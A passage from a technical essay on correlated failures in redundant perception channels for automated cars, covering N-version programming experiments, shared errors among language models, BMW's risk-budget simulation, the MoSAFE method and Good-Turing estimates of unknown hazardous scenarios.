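In very difficult conditions, voting can even make detection worse. If fog is so thick that each channel misses nine pedestrians out of ten, a two-out-of-three vote misses 97%, because a channel that detects the pedestrian is usually outvoted by the other two. Eckhardt and Lee therefore derived a condition that must hold for several versions to be better than one.

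Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions developed by different methods, which may find different inputs difficult. With d_A and d_B as the two difficulties, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[d_A] × E[d_B] + Cov(d_A, d_B)

The covariance is positive if the encounters where one channel is more likely to fail tend to be the same ones where the other is, and negative if they tend to be ones where the other is less likely to fail. Suppose the camera has its 10% failure rate only in low sun and the radar only in steel-walled tunnels. Each condition makes up 1% of encounters, and the two never coincide. Each channel's average failure rate is the same as in the fog example, but the channels fail together in only 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters, about a sixth of the rate for independent channels.

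So different channels can fail together less often than independent channels would. This requires that the conditions difficult for each channel tend not to occur together, as with sun and tunnels. If the camera's difficult conditions were simply unrelated to the radar's, the covariance would be zero and the channels would fail together as often as independent ones.

Both theories describe what to expect on average from a randomly chosen pair of versions. A manufacturer, however, needs to predict the reliability of one specific pair, which may be much better or worse than the average. Popov and Strigini (1998) address this problem in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*.

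### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out shared mistakes.

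Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already undergone several million tests. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. The test statistic was 100.5, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

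About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the possible orders of three points when checking whether they lie on a line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all occurred in programs from both universities, so common teaching doesn't explain the overlap. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems also made several of the shared mistakes.

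The result angered advocates of writing several versions of a program, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles. He and former students argued that the programming had been casual, that the acceptance tests were inadequate, and that their own experiment, which followed stricter rules, had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier Los Angeles experiments that reported failure rates. They also objected that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because faults in unrelated parts of the code had sometimes made their own programs fail on the same input.

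Results from a NASA experiment with 20 programs developed under a stricter method also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently, so casual programming is an unlikely explanation. Voting can still help. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a vote of three, an improvement of about 18 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote's failure rate would have been about one in a million, nearly 40 times lower than the observed rate.

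Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). The agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, and 48 passed the acceptance test. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the two experiments by the number of inputs, out of a million, on which at least two programs failed.

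| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but in Pascal and Rust they failed together about 70 times as often as chance would predict, compared with 10 times for the students. The nearly equal totals suggest that mostly the same inputs caused the agents' programs to fail in all three languages, though totals alone can't prove it. If they did, changing the programming language added almost no useful diversity.

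### Models that learn the same mistakes

Training can leave different learned systems with the same gaps. Researchers can easily measure this in language models by giving many of them the same questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

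That last figure doesn't carry over to pedestrian detectors. They only decide whether someone is there, so two detectors that are both wrong about an encounter always give the same wrong answer. Correlation between errors is a closer measure of what matters here, which is whether the detectors err in the same encounters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models on 568 questions, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of 15 small models that estimated quantities, after correcting for extreme values.

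The small models of one family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more overlap between models with shared characteristics, but also between some with no publicly known connection. It also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, which is its most worrying result for a car maker. Training may first remove the mistakes particular to each model and leave the cases that are difficult for all of them. If the same happens with perception channels, c will rise as they improve, and a value measured on an early version will make the finished car look safer than it is.

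Language models probably share more training material than a camera network and a radar network do, so these correlations are a poor estimate for a car with different sensors. They are a closer analogy for two networks that use the same camera. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) studied image networks and concluded that engineers can't assume independence, even when the networks use different sources of data, but it cautions that its findings do not directly apply to sensors as different as camera, lidar and radar.

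### From shared fog to slippery roads

The argument that physically different sensors rarely fail together rests more on physics than on counts of missed detections. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give reasons why camera, radar and lidar should rarely err together, but they don't give a measured rate, and the small miss probabilities in BMW's voting example are illustrative. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes a similar case for separate sensing channels. Mud on the lens blinds the camera and large metal plates on the road confuse the radar, but neither problem disables both sensors.

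These examples are sound, but each involves a condition that affects only one sensor. Werling and colleagues describe three cases in which redundancy works less well because one condition affects several parts of the car.

Radar uses radio waves and lidar uses light, but the software for both sometimes has trouble distinguishing stationary objects from the background. Both may therefore miss the same stopped car and, in a two-out-of-three vote, outvote a camera that has detected it.

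Long trucks can be difficult to track, so the car may be more likely to hit one. The car's structure and airbags can also protect people less well in a collision with a truck than in one with another car. A truck's length and mass can thus weaken two separate layers of safety: avoiding a collision and protecting people during one. An engineer who multiplies the average chance of a collision by the average chance of injury may therefore underestimate the risk.

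In the third case, a car is designed to brake to a stop if its steering control fails. On a slippery road, the steering may fail because the tyres have lost their grip, and the brakes need the same grip. The monitor correctly detects the failure and triggers the right manoeuvre, but the car can't slow down in time.

Werling and colleagues give a similar warning about rain, which shortens the distance at which the car detects obstacles and lengthens the distance it needs to stop. A hypothetical car travelling at 50 km/h detects a pedestrian at 40 m on a good road and needs 23 m to stop. In heavy rain it detects the pedestrian at 30 m and, with braking reduced to 3 m/s², needs 36 m to stop. Either change alone would leave enough room, but together they lead to a collision at about 22 km/h. An analysis that samples visibility and grip independently would produce this combination too rarely.

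Ageing can also make channels fail together. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), redundancy still works reasonably well when sunlight blinds a camera but a radar can measure distance. It can fail when the calibration between sensors drifts, because their position measurements no longer match even though each sensor appears to work normally. Bad weather can also combine with wear inside a sensor to produce symptoms that look like ordinary clutter, and sensor fusion may then accept false or misplaced objects. This combination involves both standards, since ISO 26262 covers the wear and ISO 21448 covers the weather.

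### How much the remedies help

Sensors based on different physics are the best-supported remedy. They work best against conditions that disturb one kind of signal, such as low sun, which affects cameras but not radar. They help less when the difficulty lies in the scene, as when a parked van hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar. The difficulty can also return in the software, as it does with stationary objects. Designers can look for such overlaps deliberately. Knight and Leveson recommended this for software because hardware designers already search for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make their parts differ.

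Separate training data, which BMW uses for its three channels, is a weaker remedy because separate datasets can still lack the same things. If two teams record in the same cities by day, both datasets may lack road workers at night. The remedy would be stronger if engineers compared what the datasets leave out, as well as checking that they share no recordings. BMW also checks the training and evaluation tools for errors, which is sensible because one faulty tool could damage all three channels.

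Testing can also reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the trade-off between the reliability that versions gain through debugging and the diversity they may lose. If engineers debug the camera and the radar against the same catalogue of scenarios, both will do well on those scenarios, and their remaining errors will tend to lie outside the catalogue. Separate catalogues would avoid some of this, but each channel would then go untested on problems that the other team has already found.

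The remaining option is to accept the dependence and model it. In the fog example, an engineer gets the correct rate by treating the two kinds of weather separately, multiplying within each and then adding the results. Werling and colleagues apply this principle by estimating each channel's performance in a given scenario, such as a stationary obstacle, and including the conditions that several channels share. They keep even a weak influence in the model if it affects more than one channel, because its effect on joint failures can be large.

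The model's accuracy depends on how conditions are divided into categories. Suppose half of the fog is thin, with a failure rate of 1% for each channel, and half is thick, with a rate of 19%. The average in fog is still 10%, but both channels fail together in 1.8% of foggy encounters instead of 1%. An engineer who uses one category for all fog would underestimate joint failures by almost half. The model also has no category for conditions that nobody has identified.

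According to Werling and colleagues, engineers can often remove a common cause of faults by technical means, for example by giving two computers separate power supplies, but they can only reduce the shared influences behind performance insufficiencies, not eliminate them.

### Measuring the overlap for one car

The most important figure for a given vehicle is the share of one channel's misses that the other channel also makes. Engineers need to measure it on the pair of channels they intend to sell, using the same encounters for both, and separately for each condition that might affect both.

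Joint misses should be counted by encounter rather than by camera frame, since an error in a single frame may not affect how the car drives. A joint miss is best defined as an encounter in which neither channel detects the obstacle early enough for the car to stop. For a two-out-of-three vote, joint misses must be counted for each of the three pairs of channels.

The count also needs a reference that doesn't depend on the sensors under test. If people label pedestrians using the camera images and lidar data, they can't label anyone invisible in both, so the count leaves out the most important joint misses. A test track provides an independent reference because engineers know where they put the dummy.

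Such a test can disprove independence quickly. Suppose each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000. In 100,000 encounters, independent channels would both miss the same pedestrian 0.1 times on average. Three joint misses would be strong evidence against independence, because independent channels would produce three or more in fewer than one in 6,000 such tests.

Proving independence is much harder. If the engineers find no joint misses in the 100,000 encounters, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the joint rate is below 3 in 100,000, which still allows c to be as high as 30. To show directly that the joint rate is below one in a million, they need about 3 million encounters, as many as testing the complete car would take. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion for extremely reliable software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software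 Reliability*. They found that experiments can't justify assuming independence there and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

Engineers can learn much more about conditions they already suspect, because they can stage them. In the fog example, the team could stage 1,000 encounters in fog instead of waiting for them to occur among 100,000 ordinary ones. Each channel would miss about 100 and, if the two are independent within the fog, about 10 of those would be joint misses. Fifty joint misses would show that the channels share far more than the average effect of fog. Multiplying the measured rate of joint misses by the share of driving that happens in fog gives fog's contribution to the car's overall risk.

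The result applies only to the pair of channels tested. After a software update, engineers can run the recorded sensor data through the new version, as Werling and colleagues do with their test-track experiments, and repeat the count without restaging the encounters. But a new generation of sensors requires new recordings.

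## Can a risk target for the vehicle be divided among its components?

Engineers who have measured how often two channels miss the same pedestrian still need to know whether that rate is low enough. Under ISO 21448, they have to judge it against the acceptance criterion, which limits the harm the whole vehicle may cause. But a camera team can't test its detector against a limit on deaths per hour, so someone first has to convert that limit into a requirement on the detector.

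The standard suggests this conversion but is vague about how to do it, as Werling and colleagues object. It does no more than mention the statistical methods they consider essential. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer ISO document on AI in road vehicles, doesn't explain the conversion either, because it assumes developers have already derived error rates for their AI components under the two older standards.

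BMW's framework simulates the injuries that late detections cause and compares the result with the criterion. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's MoSAFE method instead starts from a collision and works back to the detection errors that could cause it.

### What counts as acceptable risk

Engineers can base an acceptance criterion on several principles.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| GAMAB (from the French for "at least as good overall") | The new system is at least as safe as comparable existing ones. |
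| ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") | Developers reduce the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. |
| MEM ("minimum endogenous mortality") | The system adds only a small fraction to the lowest natural death rate. |
| Positive risk balance | People suffer less harm with the system on than if they had driven themselves. |

For MEM, Werling and colleagues start from a natural death rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year and allow a new technology to add a twentieth of it. For someone who uses the system for 400 hours a year, the limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. Someone who uses it for 800 hours would need a car that is twice as safe per hour. A positive risk balance doesn't depend on annual hours of use, because it compares each hour of automated driving with an hour of human driving.

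BMW uses a positive risk balance, which Werling and colleagues write as

k × λ_system < λ_human

where λ is the number of injury events per hour and k is a safety factor greater than 1. The condition has to hold separately for injuries of any kind, for severe or fatal injuries, and for deaths. It leaves out collisions that other road users cause and that the system could not have prevented.

In Werling and colleagues' example, human drivers cause 750 light injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in 10⁹ hours. The limit for severe or fatal injuries is then 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, before any safety factor. All the figures in the example are illustrative, chosen for clarity with some loss of realism.

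Restricting the ODD can make this criterion harder to meet. If a car no longer drives in rain, its makers have to compare it with people driving on dry roads, who probably crash less.

Readers of ISO 21448 disagree about which hazards are too mild to need a criterion. Betschinske and colleagues exempt a hazard that is either harmless or generally controllable, while *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) exempts it only if it is both. The paper also points out that ISO 26262 assigns no ASIL when injuries would be light and drivers could easily prevent them, however often the situation arises. Under the paper's reading of ISO 21448, such a hazard still needs a criterion, so engineers can't use the list of ASILs to find the hazards that matter for SOTIF.

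### A risk budget for one blocked lane

The criterion covers the harm from all hazards together, so BMW's engineers give each hazardous scenario a share of it. For a scenario that lasts only a few seconds, they calculate

λ_injury = λ_s × p_b × p_c × p_i

- λ_s is how often the scenario occurs per hour.
- p_b is the probability that the car behaves hazardously in it.
- p_c is the probability that this behaviour leads to a collision.
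- p_i is the probability that the collision causes an injury of the given severity.

Werling and colleagues first set p_b to 1, as if the car never reacted. If the resulting risk is a small enough part of the total limit, they accept it and write no requirement. One example is a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead in a traffic jam. They estimate that this happens 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour and causes a severe injury in one case out of ten. The risk is therefore 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or 0.4% of the limit, so the car doesn't have to detect falling trees.

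In another example, the formula shows that automatic lane changes would require a failure rate that seems unrealistically low for the planned sensors. The engineers then drop lane changes from the product.

Werling and colleagues work through one scenario in full, the partly blocked lane from their voting example, in which the vehicle ahead steers around a stopped one. It occurs once in 50 hours, so λ_s is 0.02 per hour. If the car never reacted, it would always hit the stopped vehicle, and one collision in ten would be fatal, so the scenario would cause 2 × 10⁻³ deaths per hour.

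The engineers allow it 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human death rate in the example. Solving for p_b gives

p_b = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

This is the limit of one failure in 2 million encounters that BMW can't test directly and therefore meets with a two-out-of-three vote.

This share is provisional. Werling and colleagues expect to move parts of the budget between scenarios once they know how well the system performs in each. They also have to consider the scenarios together, because a car that reacts more readily to blocked lanes may brake more often for no reason during the rest of the drive.

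### From detection distance to injury

A car that detects the obstacle a few metres too late may hit it at walking pace, or not at all if it was driving slowly. A failure probability, however, counts every late detection as a complete miss. BMW's engineers therefore describe each sensor channel by a random variable, the distance at which it first locates the obstacle accurately enough. They use another random variable for braking errors.

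In this example, the engineers use factor screening to find that detection distance depends on the obstacle's angle, its sideways position and the car's speed. They connect these factors, the detection distances and the consequences of a crash in a Bayesian network. The data come from several sources, including customers' cars, test-track experiments and accident statistics, so no single test has to cover everything from the driving situation to the consequences of a crash.

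The simulation then repeats the following steps 100,000 times:

1. It draws an encounter from the fleet data, with a speed for the car and a position for the obstacle. In 72% of cases the obstacle is a car and in 28% a truck.
2. It draws a detection distance for each of the three channels, given that encounter.
3. It finds the distance at which each channel would request braking. The two-out-of-three vote triggers at the middle one of these three distances.
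4. It calculates the collision speed as v_crash = √(v₀² − 2ad), where v₀ is the initial speed, a is the deceleration and d is the distance left when the brakes take effect. If the value under the root is negative, the car stops in time.
5. It converts the collision speed and the masses of the two vehicles into the probability of an injury.

Suppose a car at 60 km/h needs 28 m to stop, including a half-second delay before braking, and its channels detect an obstacle at 50 m, 24 m and 15 m. The vote triggers at 24 m. The car travels another 8 m before it brakes and hits the obstacle at about 28 km/h. If the obstacle is a car of the same mass, the crash changes each car's speed by about 14 km/h. If it is a truck ten times as heavy, the automated car's speed changes by about 25 km/h, and its occupants are more likely to be hurt.

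Detectors also sometimes miss the obstacle completely. When the team re-enacts the encounter 1,000 times on a test track, the channels fail as often as the three sensors did with pedestrians, so their failure probabilities are again about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. If the channels are independent, a vote among them fails about 22 times as often as the limit allows. The paper misprints the probabilities as 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000. With those values, the vote would fail about once in 9 million encounters and seem to meet the limit easily.

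### A fix outside the detectors

The simulation gives a probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ that an encounter ends in a severe or fatal injury. At one encounter in 50 hours, the rate of such injuries is 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The limit for all scenarios is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so this one scenario exceeds it by a factor of about 7.

The engineers next use a sensitivity analysis to measure how strongly each input affects the risk. The car's speed dominates. At higher speeds, all three channels detect the obstacle later, the car needs more room to stop, and crashes are more severe. More accurate braking would hardly reduce the risk.

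Werling and colleagues reject two obvious remedies. Removing each channel's wait for consistent readings before it reports an object would eliminate much of the delay, but the car would more often brake for nothing. Lowering the top speed would make the system unavailable too much of the time. The fleet data show that the obstacle is there because the next lane is congested, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. They choose a limit that brings the total risk within the criterion without noticeably reducing availability, though the paper gives no figure for the remaining risk.

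This change leaves all three detectors as they were. If the engineers had given each sensor team a fixed quota, the teams would have worked on detection distance and probably never considered the traffic in the next lane. Dividing the target is useful here because the engineers can revise the division when they learn where the risk comes from.

### Why errors per frame are the wrong measure

Developers often measure a detector by the share of camera frames in which it misses an object. That share is a poor safety requirement, because it doesn't distinguish isolated misses, which are harmless, from the long runs of misses that Czarnecki and Kuwajima warn about.

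Suppose two detectors each miss a stopped vehicle in 1% of frames. The first misses frames at random, so it hardly ever loses the vehicle for long. The second detects 99 out of 100 vehicles in every frame but never detects the other one, so a car with this detector hits one stopped vehicle in 100.

A requirement on the detector therefore has to limit dangerous sequences of errors. BMW's detection distance does this indirectly, because a run of misses at the start of an approach shortens that distance. MoSAFE derives the dangerous sequences explicitly.

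### Working back from the collision

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example is a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). It plans to brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 m behind the vehicle after 15 seconds. Its planner keeps recalculating the deceleration it needs:

a_req = v² / (2(d − 5))

where v is the speed and d the distance to the vehicle in metres. If something interrupts the braking, a_req rises, and the car brakes harder afterwards. A collision becomes unavoidable once the car would need more than its maximum of 8 m/s² to stop short of the vehicle.

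The analysis starts with the vehicle's behaviour and ignores the cause of the interruption. Interruptions can occur in countless patterns, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima report a theorem that several interruptions can always be replaced by a single one, no longer than their combined duration, that produces a faster impact. For example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to a crash at 6 m/s, and so does a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment. They can therefore calculate the worst outcome for any total duration.

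| Total time without braking | Worst impact speed | Highest severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s (28 km/h) | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s (37 km/h) | S2 |
| More than 3.57 s | 15 m/s (54 km/h) | S3 |

The classes are those of ISO 26262, from no injuries (S0) to life-threatening or fatal ones (S3).

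The engineers then work backwards through the software. In this model, the planner fails to brake whenever the tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, reports no vehicle. The tracker keeps reporting an object through a few missed frames, so it can remove the detector's misses but never add any. So if the car goes some number of frames without braking, the detector must have missed the vehicle in at least that many. At ten frames a second, a braking interruption can't cause a collision if the detector misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of the 150 frames.

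The bound is deliberately cautious. It counts every sequence with 19 misses as dangerous, although some are harmless. This only overstates the risk, and it means engineers do not have to describe every harmful sequence exactly.

The same analysis can show which errors matter little. If the car always brakes 14% less than planned, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 cm because the planner keeps compensating. Even with half the planned braking, the overshoot is less than 2 m, which is within the 5 m gap.

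Engineers can work backwards only as far as the detector, because nobody can describe all the images that would make a neural network miss a vehicle. They have to measure how often the detector produces a dangerous sequence, using test recordings grouped by weather, type of vehicle and similar conditions. They then multiply the probability of a dangerous sequence in each group by how often those conditions occur on the road, and add the results.

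Suppose the car approaches stopped vehicles twice an hour, and the target allows at most one collision per million hours from these approaches. The detector can then produce a dangerous sequence in at most 5 in 10 million approaches. If it does so in 1 in 10 million approaches in clear weather, and fog makes up 1% of approaches, the limit in fog is about 1 in 25,000. The engineers don't need to know why the detector fails in fog. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that proving which condition triggers an error may be impossible and doesn't seem necessary for safety, although lists of known triggers help to sort the test data.

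However, showing a rate of 5 in 10 million for a single detector would again take millions of approaches. MoSAFE supplies the requirement but doesn't make it easier to demonstrate. The car still needs redundant channels to make that easier, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that engineers then have to model simultaneous failures explicitly.

They tested their analysis on WISE-ADS, a complete driving program, in a detailed simulator. Using the program's real delays and braking, the model predicted that the car could fail to detect the stopped vehicle in up to 16 frames and still stay safe. They then removed the vehicle from the detector's output for 23 to 27 consecutive frames at the worst moment, with 100 runs for each number. The car crashed in none of the runs with 23 missing frames, 17% of those with 24, and all of those with 27. The prediction was too low mainly because the model assumed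 that the car accelerates as hard as it can while the vehicle is undetected.

The simulation took only 7.5 hours on one desktop computer, because the model had already shown which sequences were worth testing. Czarnecki and Kuwajima conclude that engineers can limit the risk by limiting how often the detector misses 24 or more of 56 consecutive frames. This target is less cautious than the bound of 16 frames, and it depends on the simulator, while the bound doesn't depend on the simulation runs. A hundred runs with 23 missing frames produced no crash, which shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of such cases end in a crash.

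MoSAFE also requires components that people can interpret. Czarnecki and Kuwajima write that the backward analysis doesn't work for systems made up mainly of neural networks, because engineers can't easily write requirements for the internal signals that pass between the networks. For an end-to-end model, engineers can still calculate which interruptions of braking are dangerous, but they can't translate those interruptions into detector errors.

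### Other ways to set perception requirements

Much of the other work on perception requirements states what a component must do but doesn't calculate how reliably. Patel and colleagues describe a method that uses STPA to connect triggering conditions with properties of a learned component, such as its performance. Engineers can use it to find that a detector must cope with glare, but they still need a risk calculation to decide how many misses in glare are acceptable. The same review stresses the need for scenario data covering different weather, seasons and times of day, which MoSAFE would also need in order to measure each group separately.

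*When and How Severely* sets numerical limits on the sensor noise in each scenario and on the share of severe errors. But it leaves the acceptable level of risk at release out of scope, so it does not derive its limit on severe errors from an acceptable number of injuries.

### Whether the predictions hold on the road

Both methods predict rates that are too low to observe before release, so a mistake in the model could go unnoticed. The most obvious danger is an omitted factor. In BMW's example, the chosen factors explain only about half of the variation in the logarithm of one sensor's detection distance, and the simulation treats the rest as random noise. If part of that noise has a cause that affects all three channels, such as spray from the vehicle ahead, the channels will detect obstacles late at the same time more often than the simulation predicts. Werling and colleagues reply that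 engineers can check whether the unexplained errors are correlated and, if so, model the correlation. This works for ordinary errors, which are common, but complete misses are so rare that a correlation between them may not show up in the data.

BMW's example models the connections between factors with a Gaussian copula, a formula that joins the separate distributions of several variables. The more extreme two values are, the more nearly this formula treats them as independent. If extreme values occur together on real roads, the simulation will produce those encounters too rarely. Plain random sampling also needs many runs. At the permitted failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 100,000 simulated encounters would contain an average of 0.05 failures. Werling and colleagues say that millions of samples are feasible with a simple model. For the actual driving software, they recommend methods that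 sample dangerous cases more often and then correct for the oversampling.

The simulation's stated uncertainty can also understate the real error. BMW's result of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ has a margin of about ±20%, but this covers only random sampling error in the simulation. The margin would be just as narrow if the injury model or the fleet data were wrong. To test the model itself, the engineers rerun some simulated encounters with the real vehicle and compare the results. Czarnecki and Kuwajima similarly check their equations in a simulator, whose braking behaviour had closely matched that of a real car on a test track.

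Another reason for caution is that BMW's engineers keep improving the system and the model until the simulated risk meets the criterion, which gives them a strong incentive to look for errors that overstate the risk and less incentive to look for errors that understate it. Werling and colleagues reduce this danger by validating on data that the developers have not used, and they recommend restricting the developers' access to it. They also report that the estimated risk sometimes rises when new data replace an early assumption, so the process does uncover some errors that understate the risk.

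The best test would be to publish the predicted rates before release and compare them with what happens on the road, but injuries are too rare for this. Showing that severe or fatal injuries stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour takes about 20 million hours of driving without one. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 100 hours a year in traffic jams, would need 20 years to reach that total.

The intermediate predictions are much easier to check. In one year, that fleet would meet about 20,000 partly blocked lanes. If the three channels miss the obstacle 1, 2 and 3 times in 1,000 encounters, engineers should find about 20, 40 and 60 misses in the recordings. If the channels failed independently, the vote would fail about 0.2 times, so three failures would be strong evidence that the model had underestimated how often the channels miss the same obstacle. The engineers could also check how often lanes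 are blocked and at what distances each channel detects the obstacle. The count could still leave out encounters in which all three channels miss the obstacle.

BMW assigned a team to work around the clock analysing every minimal risk manoeuvre in its customers' cars, with criteria for switching the system off on stretches of road where these manoeuvres cluster. Werling and colleagues write that all parameters were "within the expected norms", but give neither the predicted nor the observed rates.

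## How many hazardous scenarios are still unknown at release?

A risk model like BMW's covers only the scenarios its engineers have listed, but the acceptance criterion limits the harm from all scenarios. Engineers therefore have to estimate how much risk the unlisted scenarios add. They have no data on those scenarios, but they know how often the ones they have found recur.

### The heavy tail

Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary cars. Each meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and has driven a billion miles in testing. The cars differ only in how many kinds of surprise they can meet. The table shows what the testers would find.

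| | Car with 100 kinds | Car with 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| One particular kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds that appear | all 100, about ten times each | about 1,000, nearly all of them once |
| Distance between surprises after repairs | very long, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

The developers of the car with 100,000 kinds of problem have fixed a thousand of them, and the car is 1% better. Engineers call this pattern a heavy tail. Hanselaar and colleagues describe it as a large number of unusual situations that each add very little risk but together make up a significant part of daily driving.

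A heavy tail makes triggering conditions harder to find. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may be economically infeasible, even when all the evidence on known hazards suggests the car is safe enough.

Nobody has shown that real traffic is as bad as the second column, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". His arithmetic also assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. If each repair removed 50 related kinds, a thousand repairs would cover half of the 100,000. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says this should help somewhat, because engineers can infer whole classes of unusual situations from the ones they observe. The heaviness of the tail therefore depends on the car and its developers as well as on the road.

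### Counting the types that appear once

Suppose a test fleet has recorded 2,000 hazardous events, and 40 of them are of a type that appears only once in the record. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new type is

f₁ / n = 40 / 2,000 = 2%

where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of events. *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to undiscovered software errors, relates that Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

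Exactly 40 of the 2,000 events are of a type that does not appear among the other 1,999. If the order of events is random, the latest event had a 2% chance of being one of those 40, and the next event has nearly the same chance of being of a new type.

For Koopman's two cars, the estimate would be close to 0% for the one with 100 kinds of surprise and about 99% for the one with 100,000. The estimate differs even though both cars have had the same number of surprises over the same distance.

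To estimate risk from the share of events that are new types, engineers also need to know how often hazardous events occur and how much harm the new types tend to cause. If the 2,000 events came from 10 million km of driving, the car encounters a hazardous event every 5,000 km on average and a new type every 250,000 km.

### What has to be true for the estimate to hold

The recorded events have to be independent and come from the same mix of conditions that customers will meet. A fleet that tests mainly on dry days will see few of the types of event that rain causes. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) corrects for such differences by giving more weight to conditions that the tests undersample. This requires knowing how common each condition is in testing and in service. Weighting can't correct for a condition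 that is missing from the tests, such as fog if the fleet never drove in it.

Engineers need the same correction when they deliberately search for problems. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from Waymo researchers that concentrates on situations where the car is likely to perform badly. The method found ten times as many problems as random sampling and estimated their frequency more precisely. An engineer who simply counted the types in such a sample would get a meaningless percentage, because the sample overrepresents difficult cases.

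Deciding when to stop testing can also distort the result. A team that checks the estimate every week and releases the car the first time it drops below 2% will sometimes stop when the estimate is low only by chance. Li and colleagues therefore construct an upper limit that remains valid however often the team checks. They tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that fewer than one session in ten would reveal a new type of failure.

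A car needs a far lower limit than one in ten. If the limit were one new type of hazardous event per million trips, the 3/r rule from the crash statistics would require about 3 million trips, even if no new type appeared.

The estimate is also imprecise. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is about 0.62/n at worst. For 2,000 events, that is a typical error of up to 1.8 percentage points, almost as large as the 2% itself. The error is smaller for most distributions. However, *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without assumptions about the distribution, no method can reliably estimate a small unseen share with low relative error. If every type in the record has occurred at least twice, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, which engineers should not trust.

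### What counts as a type

The estimate also depends on how engineers sort the events, even when the car and the recordings stay the same. Of the 40 types seen once, one might be a child in a carnival costume and another a man bent over a pushchair. If engineers put both under "pedestrian with an unusual outline" and merge other types in the same way, they might be left with 8 types seen once and an estimate of 0.4%. If they instead split every type by weather and time of day, they might have 300, and the estimate would be 15%.

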